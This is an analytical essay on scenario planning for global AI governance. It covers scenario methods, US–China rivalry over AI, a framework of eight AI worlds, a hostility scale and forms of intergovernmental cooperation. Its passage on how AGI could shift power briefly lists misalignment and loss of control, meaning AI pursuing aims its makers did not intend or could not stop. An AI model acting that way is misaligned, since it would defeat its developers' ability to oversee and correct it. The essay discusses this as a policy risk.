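# Great-power rivalry and intergovernmental cooperation in scenarios of global AI governance

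## Scenarios, great powers and intergovernmental institutions

A scenario is an internally consistent description of a possible future, not a prediction. People who plan for the long-term governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use it, often write several scenarios instead of one forecast. Two questions recur across these scenarios. One is how the major powers, chiefly the United States and China, will compete over AI. The other is what institutions governments will have for dealing with AI jointly, and what those institutions will be able to do.

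### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast states what its author expects to happen, often with a probability. A forecaster might put the chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty on AI by 2035 at one in ten. A scenario writer would instead describe a world in which they had signed one, including what had alarmed them, who had pressed for talks, and what each side let the other inspect. The writer would also describe a world in which the talks had failed, without claiming that either was more likely.

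In *Scenarios*, the economist Pierre Wack (1985) explained why an organisation might want to use scenarios. Wack had run the planning group at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell that studied conditions outside the company. He argued that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today, so they do well for years at a time and then fail at turning points, when their clients most need them. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. He thought firms should accept the uncertainty and reason with it rather than hire better forecasters.

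Wilkinson points out in *The Role of the OECD in International Foresight* that every forecast assumes some scenario, even if the forecaster never writes it down.

Some things about the future are already settled. Scenario writers distinguish premises, which hold in every scenario of a set, from uncertainties, which vary between scenarios. Wack illustrated what is already settled with heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain knows that the water will reach Rishikesh within two days and the cities downstream some days later. A single subject can include both a premise and an uncertainty. *The future(s) of global governance* (Saz-Carranza, Rueda-Sabater et al., 2024) presents four scenarios of the world in 2035, built for GLOBE, an EU-funded research project. It treats climate change as a premise and what governments do about it as an uncertainty.

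An early experiment at Shell's French company illustrates the remaining terms. Around 1970 its planners did not know how much natural gas would come to market, or whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured national companies and held down Shell's share. Each uncertainty can be drawn as a line, or axis, with opposed outcomes as its end points. One axis runs from little gas to plentiful gas, and the other from an unchanged regime to a liberalised one. Crossing the two axes gives four combinations, or quadrants, such as plentiful gas under an unchanged regime. All four shared the premise that gas was the only fuel able to compete with oil.

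Wack wrote that combining obvious uncertainties had led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". The planners benefited later, when they studied how the uncertainties affected one another and found that some outcomes they had thought open were close to inevitable and others impossible. A quadrant is one of many possible starting points for writing a scenario.

### Kahn and Shell

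The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it meant the outline of a plot and instructions for the people backstage. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) repeats a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, after Hollywood had dropped it in favour of "screenplay". Kahn studied nuclear war in the 1950s. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) relates that he laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union and thereby convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, some much less bad than others.

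*The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defines a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". Because analysts have to work out the sequence, they must consider where a different decision would have changed events and deal with details that an abstract discussion lets them skip. Kahn also valued scenarios as artificial case histories for subjects with few real cases, such as nuclear war. Rivalry over very capable AI is another such subject.

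Critics objected that scenarios might be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn replied that nobody uses a scenario to predict, that critics could hardly be sure what was remote from a reality still unknown, and that they should criticize bad scenarios, not the method. His reply is fair up to a point, but it also makes the method hard to fault, since no event can prove a scenario wrong the way the 1982 recession proved the forecasters wrong.

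Shell took the technique from Kahn. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland joined a 1967 exercise at the Hudson Institute, where Kahn was by then based, and Shell began its own trial in 1971. In September 1972 the planners showed top management two families of scenarios. In the first family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when the producing states were due to renegotiate prices. Depending on the scenario, private companies coped, governments intervened, or nobody solved the problem and an energy crisis followed.

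The second family of scenarios described what would have to be true for business to carry on as usual. One scenario required about ten years of low economic growth. Another required three miracles at once. For the first, a geological one, every oil region had to yield the reserves required, and Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. Even with only three regions and independent odds, the chance of all of them succeeding would be below 3%. The planners included this scenario so that managers could see how much they were taking for granted.

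Shell's planners had foreseen an event like the embargo of autumn 1973, but they missed its date by more than a year. The company also made less use of the warning than its later reputation suggests. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of its critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that a good document was not enough and that the planners had to change how managers saw the world.

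Wack had an interest in how his own work was judged. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, describes the management writing that followed his articles as mythmaking. It also finds that Shell circulated its first scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and went on using scenarios to project a future in which oil companies led the way in overcoming any limits on resources. Scenarios can be used to persuade as well as to inquire, so readers of AI scenarios have the same reason to ask who wrote them and what the writers hoped for.

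### Five tests of a scenario set

Spaniol and Rowland collected 77 definitions of a scenario and found that they overlap heavily, although writers on the method often complain that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. Scenarios concern the future and the forces outside their users' control, take the form of a plausible narrative, and come in sets whose members differ meaningfully.

Five tests of scenario quality are in common use, and Saz-Carranza and colleagues take theirs from a 1998 text by Wilson. One is that a scenario should be *plausible*, meaning only that it could happen. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which presents software that generates scenarios automatically, stresses that every scenario in a set counts as equally plausible, whatever its odds. The test is loose and depends on who applies it. Kahn warned against keeping to the most plausible cases, because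 history contains sequences of events that few observers would have believed beforehand.

A scenario should also be *internally consistent*, meaning that its parts must not conflict. Abdelwahed and colleagues give a simplified version of the oil crisis as an example. If a cartel imposes an embargo and then splits, the embargo cannot simply stay in force, because no united cartel is left to enforce it. The GLOBE team applied the same test when it rejected any world that combined a split between the superpowers with fluid relations among governments in general. That decision bears directly on AI, and it is not obviously right.

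The third test is whether the scenarios in a set are *differentiated*, meaning that they differ from one another in structure and are not variations on one base case. Wack's example of a set that failed was a pair of scenarios in which oil cost $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995.

Fourth, scenarios should be *useful for a decision*, and whether they are depends on whose decision it is. Shell's first exploratory set covered a wide range of futures and each scenario was internally consistent, but the managers who saw the set could not use it. Finally, scenarios should *challenge received views*, though there is a practical limit to this. Wack always included one surprise-free scenario, even though he thought such futures rarely happen, because managers tend to reject the whole exercise if they recognise nothing of their own outlook in it.

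The tests therefore conflict to some extent, and applying them takes judgement. A set of scenarios may pass all five and still omit what actually happens. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) observe in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* that there is still little research on how to establish a scenario's quality. Abdelwahed and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether scenario planning reduces biases such as tunnel vision.

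### Scenarios in government

Governments and international bodies took up the method within a few years of Shell. In the late 1970s, several member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, launched a scenario project called Interfutures. It identified four critical issues, including new forms of international collaboration. The OECD returned to that subject in 2020 and 2021 with three scenarios of global collaboration over the following fifteen years. Its staff designed each scenario to challenge one or two assumptions important to the organisation. Outside consultation began at a meeting of more than 200 government foresight practitioners from 38 countries.

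In the United States, the best-known series was Global Trends, which the National Intelligence Council began in the 1990s. With the European Union's Institute for Security Studies, the council also wrote *Global Governance 2025* (2010), a study of international institutions that described four futures: a world that barely keeps afloat, a world of regions walled off from one another, a concert of powers that reforms the system after a severe threat, and a world in which conflict prevails and tension between the United States and China grows. Because the last scenario assumes that suspicion makes it impossible to reform global institutions, readers cannot learn from it what would happen if the two powers stayed hostile while some institutions worked. Saz-Carranza and colleagues treated rivalry and cooperation separately, listing "superpower dynamics" and "intergovernmental dynamics" among a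 dozen uncertainties.

In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) abolished the group responsible for the American series, Global Trends. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and breaking professional standards in its 2025 draft. *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, from Straight Arrow News, reported a different explanation from former officials, who said the draft's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's message on fossil fuels.

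### Great powers, shared institutions and AI

A great power is a state that can shape the international order on its own. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, the term currently covers the United States and China, where companies build most of these systems. In *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Dafoe explains that great powers live in what scholars of international relations call anarchy, where no authority above them can make and enforce law, so each ultimately relies on its own force. When one arms for its own safety, the others feel less safe and arm in turn, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

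AI fits easily into the dilemma. Like steam power or electricity, it is a general purpose technology with many uses, including military ones. Dafoe argues that mastering the mature forms of such technologies is nearly a requirement for great-power status. A government that believes this has reason to treat a rival's progress as its own loss and to hurry, and a developer in a hurry may cut corners on safety. Arms control offers limited help because peaceful and military uses of AI are hard to separate.

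Some of the damage would fall outside the state that took the risk. Economists call the side effects of one party's actions on others externalities, and Dafoe proposes judging institutions by whether their reach matches the reach of the externalities they have to manage. Self-driving cars are an easy case because they mainly endanger other people on the same roads, and national traffic-safety agencies already exist. An AI system that speeds up a military crisis beyond human control, or one that its developers cannot control at all, may harm people in countries that had no say in building it, and no national agency has authority over both the developer and everyone at risk.

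Intergovernmental organisations, whose members are states, are the usual candidates for filling such a gap. Formal ones, such as the United Nations, rest on a treaty and have a permanent secretariat, while informal ones, such as the G20, are standing forums. This difference affects what each can do. Stronger institutions also carry a danger, since Dafoe notes that any political cure for anarchy risks excessive centralisation and, at the extreme, a global tyranny. Scenario writers should therefore not assume that the cooperative end of the axis leads to a good outcome.

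Rivalry and cooperation recur as a pair because rivalry concerns what states want from each other, while cooperation concerns the institutions and procedures they have for reaching and keeping agreements. Nuclear weapons show that a shared wish is not enough to secure cooperation. Governments broadly agree that nuclear war would be terrible but, as Dafoe points out, they have been unable to reduce the world's arsenal even to the low hundreds of warheads. Hostility, meanwhile, may not rule out every agreement. In the GLOBE scenario with the worst relations between Washington and Beijing, the two still agree on regulating large technology companies. The scenario is fictional and so isn't evidence, but it describes a combination that a single scale from conflict to harmony would hide.

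An analyst building scenarios on these two uncertainties first has to define rivalry precisely enough to tell one degree of it from another, and then do the same for cooperation between governments. The analyst then checks whether the two move together, because if they always did, one axis would be enough. After that, the analyst can combine them with other uncertainties into a set of scenarios, extend the scenarios over several decades and compare them with other published AI governance scenarios. The remaining steps are to judge how likely the scenarios are, check them against events, test policies across the set and finally decide how much one can conclude from such scenarios.

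## Defining great-power rivalry as an uncertainty

### Rivalry as a premise

The first decision about rivalry is whether to hold it constant across a set of scenarios or let it vary. *The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, holds it constant. The report describes four versions of the global economic order (GEO) in 2040. In all four, the United States and China remain strategic and economic rivals, and each cares more about gaining on the other than about raising world output.

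The four futures still differ a good deal. In "G vs G", the American and Chinese governments use trade and finance as weapons, and the OECD counts 100 cases of economic coercion in its annual review, most of them by these two. In "G2", the two governments hold yearly summits, have signed agreements on AI safety and economic security measures, and share some technology, but nothing cutting-edge. In "G Zero", the United States has given up economic leadership and competes with China largely alone. In "GX", a few American and Chinese technology firms have grown powerful enough to steer policy.

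Rivalry combines a belief that the other side's gains are one's own losses with a willingness to act on that belief. The Blavatnik team kept the belief the same in all four scenarios and varied the willingness to act on it. This left room to explore other questions, such as how far technology firms capture the state. It also meant the team did not have to write a future in which the two powers simply get along, which many officials would dismiss as naive.

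As a result, nobody can use the set to test a strategy against the end of the rivalry. They also can't test it against the worst case, because the team ruled out a global war, along with China replacing the United States as the dominant economic power. Those exclusions are defensible in a study of trade and finance, but for AI they remove some of the outcomes that planners worry about most.

The premise also fits "G2" poorly. In that scenario, China accepts stability and influence in place of overall economic size, which is odd for a government that judges its success by relative gains. The United States has a lead comfortable enough to explain its restraint, but the scenario offers less explanation for China's.

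A premise can also include a claim that somebody had an interest in promoting. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a national commission, chaired by Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition in AI. The commission's requests included a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. Its warning may still have been correct, but a scenario writer should look for evidence from people who had less to gain.

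In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people in the AI industry argue that America must slow down, that it can't unless China does, and that China won't, so America can't either. He notes that people defend this reasoning just after admitting that they are not experts on China. Any scenario in which China always races assumes that China won't slow down, so it cannot show what would follow if China were willing to.

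Wack treated a premise as settled only if the events that would produce it had already happened. Hostile beliefs in Washington and Beijing are probably settled for the next few years, so a set of scenarios that looks three years ahead can reasonably hold them constant. Over fifteen years, both countries will change leaders and may change these beliefs. Scenarios for either period should vary how the two governments act, since they could change course within months.

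### Four meanings of the word

Scenario writers who treat great-power rivalry as an uncertainty have to say which aspects of it vary. Rivalries can differ in the number of powers involved, how hostile they are, what they compete for and how capability is spread between them. Each of these can change independently of the others.

Most AI scenarios assume two powers, which fits the current distribution of resources. Winter-Levy and Leicht (Foreign Affairs, 2026) estimate that the United States and China together have 90% of computing power and 70% of top researchers. The Blavatnik team needed more actors because it was writing about trade. It gave the European Union its own range of behaviour and sorted other countries into three types, including "connectors" such as the United Arab Emirates, which do business with both sides.

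An article in The Wire China argues that American companies use the threat of Chinese artificial general intelligence (AGI) to justify racing one another, rather than China, to build it. AGI is usually defined as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. If the article is right, relations between the American and Chinese governments affect the pace of development less than most scenarios assume.

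Hostility is how much harm each side is willing to do or risk. The same article mentions two American measures short of attack. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist, and the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. The two sides need not be equally hostile. Experts at a meeting reported on by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race.

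The two countries may also be competing for different things. In an interview published by Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia, a researcher concluded that there is "no single war between the U.S. and China". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts American firms, four of which have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, with Chinese firms that compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products. The American firms are competing to reach the frontier, while the Chinese firms are competing over diffusion, meaning how widely people and businesses use a country's systems at home and abroad.

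Capability is also separate from relations, because the gap between the two countries can close whether relations are warm or cold. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives estimates that the American lead in models shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three months. Which country leads also depends on the area of competition. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, China appears to lead in diffusion and the United States at the frontier. The American AI company Anthropic wrote two scenarios for 2028 that hold the rivalry fixed and vary only the size of the American lead.

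Two exercises can therefore use the same word to mean different things. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs* in the same month as the Blavatnik team's set, offers a framework in which the open question about China is whether it is racing to the frontier. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser until 2025, and Tal Feldman had built AI systems for the US government.

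Matching the Blavatnik scenarios to Sullivan and Feldman's by the labels "high rivalry" and "low rivalry" would pair the wrong ones. If China trained no giant models but sold cheap ones across Asia and Africa, bundled them with loans and punished countries that bought American models, that would be rivalry at full strength under the Blavatnik definition, but China would not be racing on Sullivan and Feldman's axis. If both countries developed frontier AI as fast as they could but held yearly summits and kept to an AI safety agreement, Sullivan and Feldman would call that racing, although it would resemble the calmest of the Blavatnik scenarios.

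### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman built their framework on three questions, each with two answers.

They first ask whether AI will progress to superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or stay "bounded and jagged". In the bounded case, progress stops for a long period, and systems that excel at mathematics or coding still struggle with judgement or physical tasks. The value of a lead depends on the answer, since even a narrow lead in superintelligence could be decisive. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal also treats AI's effect on geopolitics as dependent on how the technology develops.

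The next question is how easily others can catch up. Rivals might steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or use distillation, training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up is hard if capability depends on things that are difficult to copy, such as specialised hardware, data and experienced staff.

The third question is whether China is racing to the frontier by paying for huge training runs and competing laboratories, or concentrating on adoption and expecting to copy breakthroughs later. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, so there are eight possible worlds.

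| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the competition looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race, with lasting advantage for the winner |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the top and other countries grow uneasy |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads to many actors, perhaps including rogue states |
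| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead that others can soon erase |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding innovation race with lower stakes |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad, with constant pressure to keep innovating |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, much like the one over 5G |

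Sullivan and Feldman match each world with policies, from a government crash programme in World One to a drive to export American systems in World Eight. Their descriptions also show that racing and hostility do not always go together. In World One, where the race is fiercest, they think Washington and Beijing could plausibly agree to limit development, because both would fear losing control of superintelligence. The agreement would be fragile, since each side would distrust the other and gain a great deal by cheating. They judge that such a deal could be more viable in World Three, though still hard to enforce, because both governments would see the danger of everyone else having the technology too.

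World Eight has no race to the frontier and no restraint agreement. The two countries still compete throughout to supply infrastructure to the rest of the world, so the absence of a race does not mean their relations are friendly.

Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that their three questions are not independent, because whether China races depends in part on Beijing's views on the other two, how fast AI is advancing and how hard it will be to catch up. A government that expects superintelligence and doubts it could copy the technology later has strong reason to race, while one that expects bounded progress and easy copying does not need to spend the money.

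Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose superintelligence and bounded progress are equally likely, and catching up is equally likely to be easy or hard. If China also had a 50% chance of racing, independent of the other two questions, each world would have a probability of 12.5%. But suppose China races with a probability of 90% when superintelligence is coming and catching up is hard, 10% when progress is bounded and catching up is easy, and 50% in the mixed cases. Worlds One and Eight then each have a probability of 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, Worlds Two and Seven fall to 2.5% each, and the other four stay at 12.5%. Worlds One and Eight are now nine times as likely as Worlds Two and Seven, but a planner who looked at one question at a time would notice no difference, because the overall probability that China races is still 50%.

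World Two remains possible because Beijing acts on its own judgement, which may be wrong. It could decline to race because it expected progress to stall, and then find that it was mistaken. Sullivan and Feldman expect that it would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. World Two may therefore last only until Beijing corrects its mistake, and then give way to another world. They note a different problem in World Four, where China could be racing in secret, so that American planners would not know which world they were in.

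American conduct has no axis. That suits readers in Washington, who are trying to decide American policy, but a planner in Brussels or Delhi has to treat American conduct as uncertain too. The Blavatnik team did so by considering three ways the United States might behave: it could withdraw from leadership, reform institutions with partners, or press its own interests by hard power. These options do not fall along a single line, and the team chose not to arrange them as an axis.

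### Whether China is pursuing AGI

Analysts disagree about which answer to Sullivan and Feldman's third question is true today. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI and want to use AI as a general purpose technology. The translator's introduction to *PLA Daily translation*, an English version of an article on AGI and war from the Chinese military's newspaper, calls this the prevailing expert view. Official documents give it some support. The introduction describes China's AI+ Action Plan of August 2025 as industrial policy that puts diffusion first, and the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying notes in China-US Focus that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

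The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* makes the opposing case by looking at both state policy and what companies do. The state builds computing centres and funds research, and firms turn breakthroughs into products. One of these firms is Alibaba, whose chief executive has called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. On this reading, China can pursue both diffusion and AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* imagines a debate between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic points out that Beijing at first favoured narrow applications, and that its much-publicised AI "megaproject" received only $300 million, spread across dozens of small projects. The believer answers that priorities shifted in spring 2023, when the Politburo spoke explicitly of developing AGI.

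China may also be pursuing AGI in another way. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, agree that China is ahead in deploying AI across society but deny that it has given up on AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* examines the idea of reaching general intelligence through machines that learn by acting in the physical world. If Chinese laboratories pursue that idea seriously, an analyst who measures racing by the size of training runs would miss the race.

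*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses four lenses to judge whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. Stokes thinks the best description is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. That seems the safest reading of the evidence, but it is hard to fit into any framework that requires a yes-or-no answer. Sullivan and Feldman anticipated this problem. They concede that different Chinese institutions may act differently, but hold that the country as a whole will still come close to one pattern or the other.

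### From AGI to power

Sullivan and Feldman leave the arrival of very capable AI open. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the two powers would then do. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports this as an assumption that AGI is inevitable, but Stokes expressly declines to judge whether or when it will come. Scenario writers should expect this mistake, since readers often take a premise for a forecast.

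Stokes argues that a country would not dominate others merely by having AGI. It would have to put the technology to work on specific, valuable tasks, more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and sometimes that would fail. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment
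- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend or that they can no longer stop
- political effects that follow from the rest

The fourth mechanism differs from the first three because it could reduce the leader's power. The mechanisms also differ in how well they fit the definition of rivalry, which depends on whether one side's gain is the other's loss. Military advantage nearly fits this definition. Growth need not, since a richer China could also buy more from abroad. Loss of control might hurt both countries, whichever of them caused it. Two governments could therefore be fierce rivals over one mechanism and have a common interest in another. Stokes expects this tension to persist and advises policymakers to manage it instead of choosing either unrestrained competition or unrealistic cooperation.

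He then divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Each phase gives the two governments different reasons to act. A country that sees its rival on the cusp may think it has one last chance to intervene. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that the lagging country could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In Stokes's account, the United States also considers military strikes on Chinese data centres, but he formally recommends only an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene.

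Hostility could therefore rise sharply in the middle of a scenario even if neither government changed its aims. Stokes adds that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government unsure whether its rival is close to AGI might wait too long, or might attack a rival that was far from it. Kreps and Brundage, two contributors to RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), disagree over whether the main danger lies in this period of ambiguity or in the race itself.

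### A five-point scale

Readers can interpret a phrase such as "high rivalry" differently. A scale helps if each point describes conduct that an observer could check. The scale below measures only hostility, using four kinds of conduct.

| Point | Export controls | Official contacts | Sabotage | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accommodation | Each country sells the other most AI chips and models | Ministers and technical staff meet on a fixed schedule | No state-backed theft or damage comes to light | Each side notifies the other of major military AI tests |
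| 2. Managed competition | Governments bar the best chips and license the next tier | Governments hold regular talks on AI | Isolated theft leads to complaints or prosecutions | Both sides build military AI and follow agreed measures against accidents |
| 3. Open competition | Controls cover most advanced chips and the machines that make them | Talks are occasional and mostly unofficial | Organised campaigns copy the other side's technology but damage nothing | Both sides build military AI with no agreed measures |
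| 4. Confrontation | Near-total bans extend to allies' firms | Only a crisis line remains | Covert cyberattacks damage laboratories or data centres | Forces that rely on AI face each other in a stand-off |
| 5. Conflict | A full embargo or blockade | Diplomatic relations end | Open physical sabotage | Armed strikes on data centres or on the other side's forces |

Relations in 2026 do not fit any one row exactly. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, covers the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China after years of tighter controls. That decision suggests point 2. On contacts, the two presidents agreed in May to open a government dialogue on AI, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua University collection on Chinese and American AI. Until then much of the conversation had been unofficial,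 including 14 rounds between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution since October 2019, so the agreement is a move from point 3 towards point 2.

The columns for sabotage and military use look worse. The CNAS digest describes campaigns in which Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models to distil them. This puts sabotage at point 3 if the campaigns are as organised as the think tank's researchers believe. In the same digest, Stokes and his colleague Daniel Remler urge talks on measures to prevent accidents with military AI, which suggests that the two governments have not yet agreed on such measures, so military use is at point 3 too.

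The numbers are ranks, so averaging them would mislead. Suppose one pair of countries has a near-total chip ban but otherwise behaves as at point 2, scoring 4, 2, 2 and 2. Another pair trades chips freely, talks regularly and follows agreed military measures, but their hackers wreck each other's data centres, so they score 1, 2, 4 and 2. The averages, 2.5 and 2.25, are similar, but the second pair is much closer to war.

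A worse error is to let the scale measure two dimensions at once. This happens if it is relabeled from "no race" at the bottom to "all-out race" at the top, so that it covers both how hostile the powers are and whether they are competing for the frontier. The version of World One with a restraint agreement then has no place on it, because China is racing, which belongs near the top, and the two governments are negotiating limits, which belongs near the bottom. A world with heavy coercion over whose systems third countries buy, but no rush to superintelligence, doesn't fit either, because the coercion belongs near the top and the lack of a race near the bottom. A writer who averages the two dimensions will put both worlds at point 3, even though the urgent danger in the first is an accident with superintelligence and in the second is a trade war that other countries cannot escape.

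Recording the object of competition separately, as "frontier", "diffusion" or "both", solves this. Capability also needs its own entry, but export controls make it hard to separate from hostility. A chip ban is a hostile act, but it also makes catching up harder, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. If a scenario set uses export controls to measure hostility, its hostile worlds will therefore tend to have a wide capability gap, partly because of that choice of measure. The reason for a change in controls also matters. A government may permit chip sales because relations have improved, or because it wants its rival to depend on its hardware.

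The column for official contacts raises a similar difficulty if rivalry and intergovernmental cooperation are used as separate axes. If regular talks both lower the rivalry score and raise the cooperation score, the two axes will appear to move together whatever governments do. The column should record only whether the two governments are talking. Any agreements they sign or institutions they build belong on the cooperation axis.

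## Defining intergovernmental cooperation as an uncertainty

Cooperation between governments needs as careful a definition as rivalry does. A scale from "weak" to "strong" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it measures how many states take part or how tightly they are bound. Otherwise, a writer could apply "strong" to an organisation that has nearly every state as a member but no power over them, or to an agreement that tightly binds two governments and excludes all others, and readers would not know which was meant.

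### Six dimensions

Institutions differ in who belongs to them, whether their rules are legally binding, which decisions members hand over, how anyone checks compliance, what happens to a member that cheats, and what the members aim to achieve. The table below gives three levels for each of these except the aim, which has no natural order.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
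| Membership | Two states | A chosen group | Any state that wishes to join |
| Legal force | Political statements | A treaty with general duties | A treaty with precise duties |
| Delegated authority | Members decide everything by agreement | Staff or experts study and propose | A body can bind members that disagree |
| Verification | Members report on themselves, or nobody reports | Outsiders review the reports | Inspectors or instruments check the facts |
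| Enforcement | None | Other members can withdraw benefits | The body can order penalties |

A higher level is not necessarily better, and an institution can be high on one dimension and low on another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants, which is verification at level 3, but it cannot punish a state they catch breaking the rules. It reports the state to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. A scenario with "an IAEA for AI" therefore defines much of how inspection would work but leaves enforcement almost entirely open.

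The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offers a usable list of four aims for cooperation: building a shared scientific understanding of AI, setting norms and standards, spreading access to the benefits, and protecting collective security. The aim matters because two institutions with identical powers would lead to very different outcomes if one existed to restrain frontier AI and the other to supply it to countries that had none.

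In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) sort institutions somewhat differently. They ask whether rules cover one application or many, whether a single institution is central, whether the rules are hard law or soft law (such as guidelines and codes), whether public or private bodies make them, and whether they extend to military AI. Their aim was to map existing rules. A scenario writer also needs to know how an agreement would be verified and enforced, because agreements between distrustful powers are likely to break down over verification and enforcement.

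Their distinction between civilian and military AI is still useful. They suggest that civilian rules leave more room than military ones for both sides to gain. Even close cooperation on medical AI and self-driving cars may have no effect on the arms race, so a scenario should specify whether the institution covers civilian AI, military AI or both.

### Forms of cooperation

Five dimensions with three levels each give 243 combinations, not counting differences in the aim of cooperation. That is too many to write a scenario for each, and many combinations make little sense, such as strong penalties with no way to detect who has broken the rules. In practice, scenario writers choose among a few familiar forms of cooperation.

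Governments could cooperate through a single global authority. In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of OpenAI, proposed an international agency for superintelligence modelled on the IAEA. Such an authority might set a threshold of computing power. Developers planning to train a model above the threshold would declare it, inspectors would examine the data centre and test the model, and a governing board would decide whether the work could continue. The authority could govern only the most dangerous applications, or only an input such as large-scale computing, rather than all AI. The board is the weak point of this arrangement because the United States and China would both have to accept that other countries might outvote them.

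A **regime complex** is a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. Climate policy has one, made up of a UN framework convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks, and groups of large economies that meet separately. An AI version might have one body assessing evidence, another writing technical standards, a fund paying for computing in poor countries, and separate talks on weapons. Each could start work without waiting for the others. But if a danger fell outside all their mandates, no one would have the authority to assign it.

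**Rival bloc institutions.** This scenario also has several institutions, but hardly any state belongs to institutions in both blocs. Each bloc would test and certify models by its own rules, so a hospital in a third country might be unable to connect a Chinese diagnostic system to American software. Third countries could bargain effectively while both blocs were courting them, but much less effectively once either bloc demanded exclusivity.

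**Minilateral clubs** are small, selective groups of states that cooperate because they share an interest or control something that others need. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the American-led Pax Silica as such a coalition, whose members justify it by supply-chain security and economic advantage rather than shared democratic values. A club whose members made most of the world's advanced chips could refuse to sell them to countries that did not accept its safety rules. This threat would weaken over time as excluded countries developed their own chip production. *GIGA Focus*, a series from a Hamburg research institute, reported that China was investing in its own chip production in response to export restrictions by the United States and its partners (GIGA 2025).

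**A bilateral US–China agreement** would cover most of the world's frontier AI with only two signatories, so this form of cooperation could achieve the most restraint with the least negotiation. It is also the hardest to verify. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. Inspectors who only counted chips and measured electricity use would need less confidential information, but they would learn less about what a model could do.

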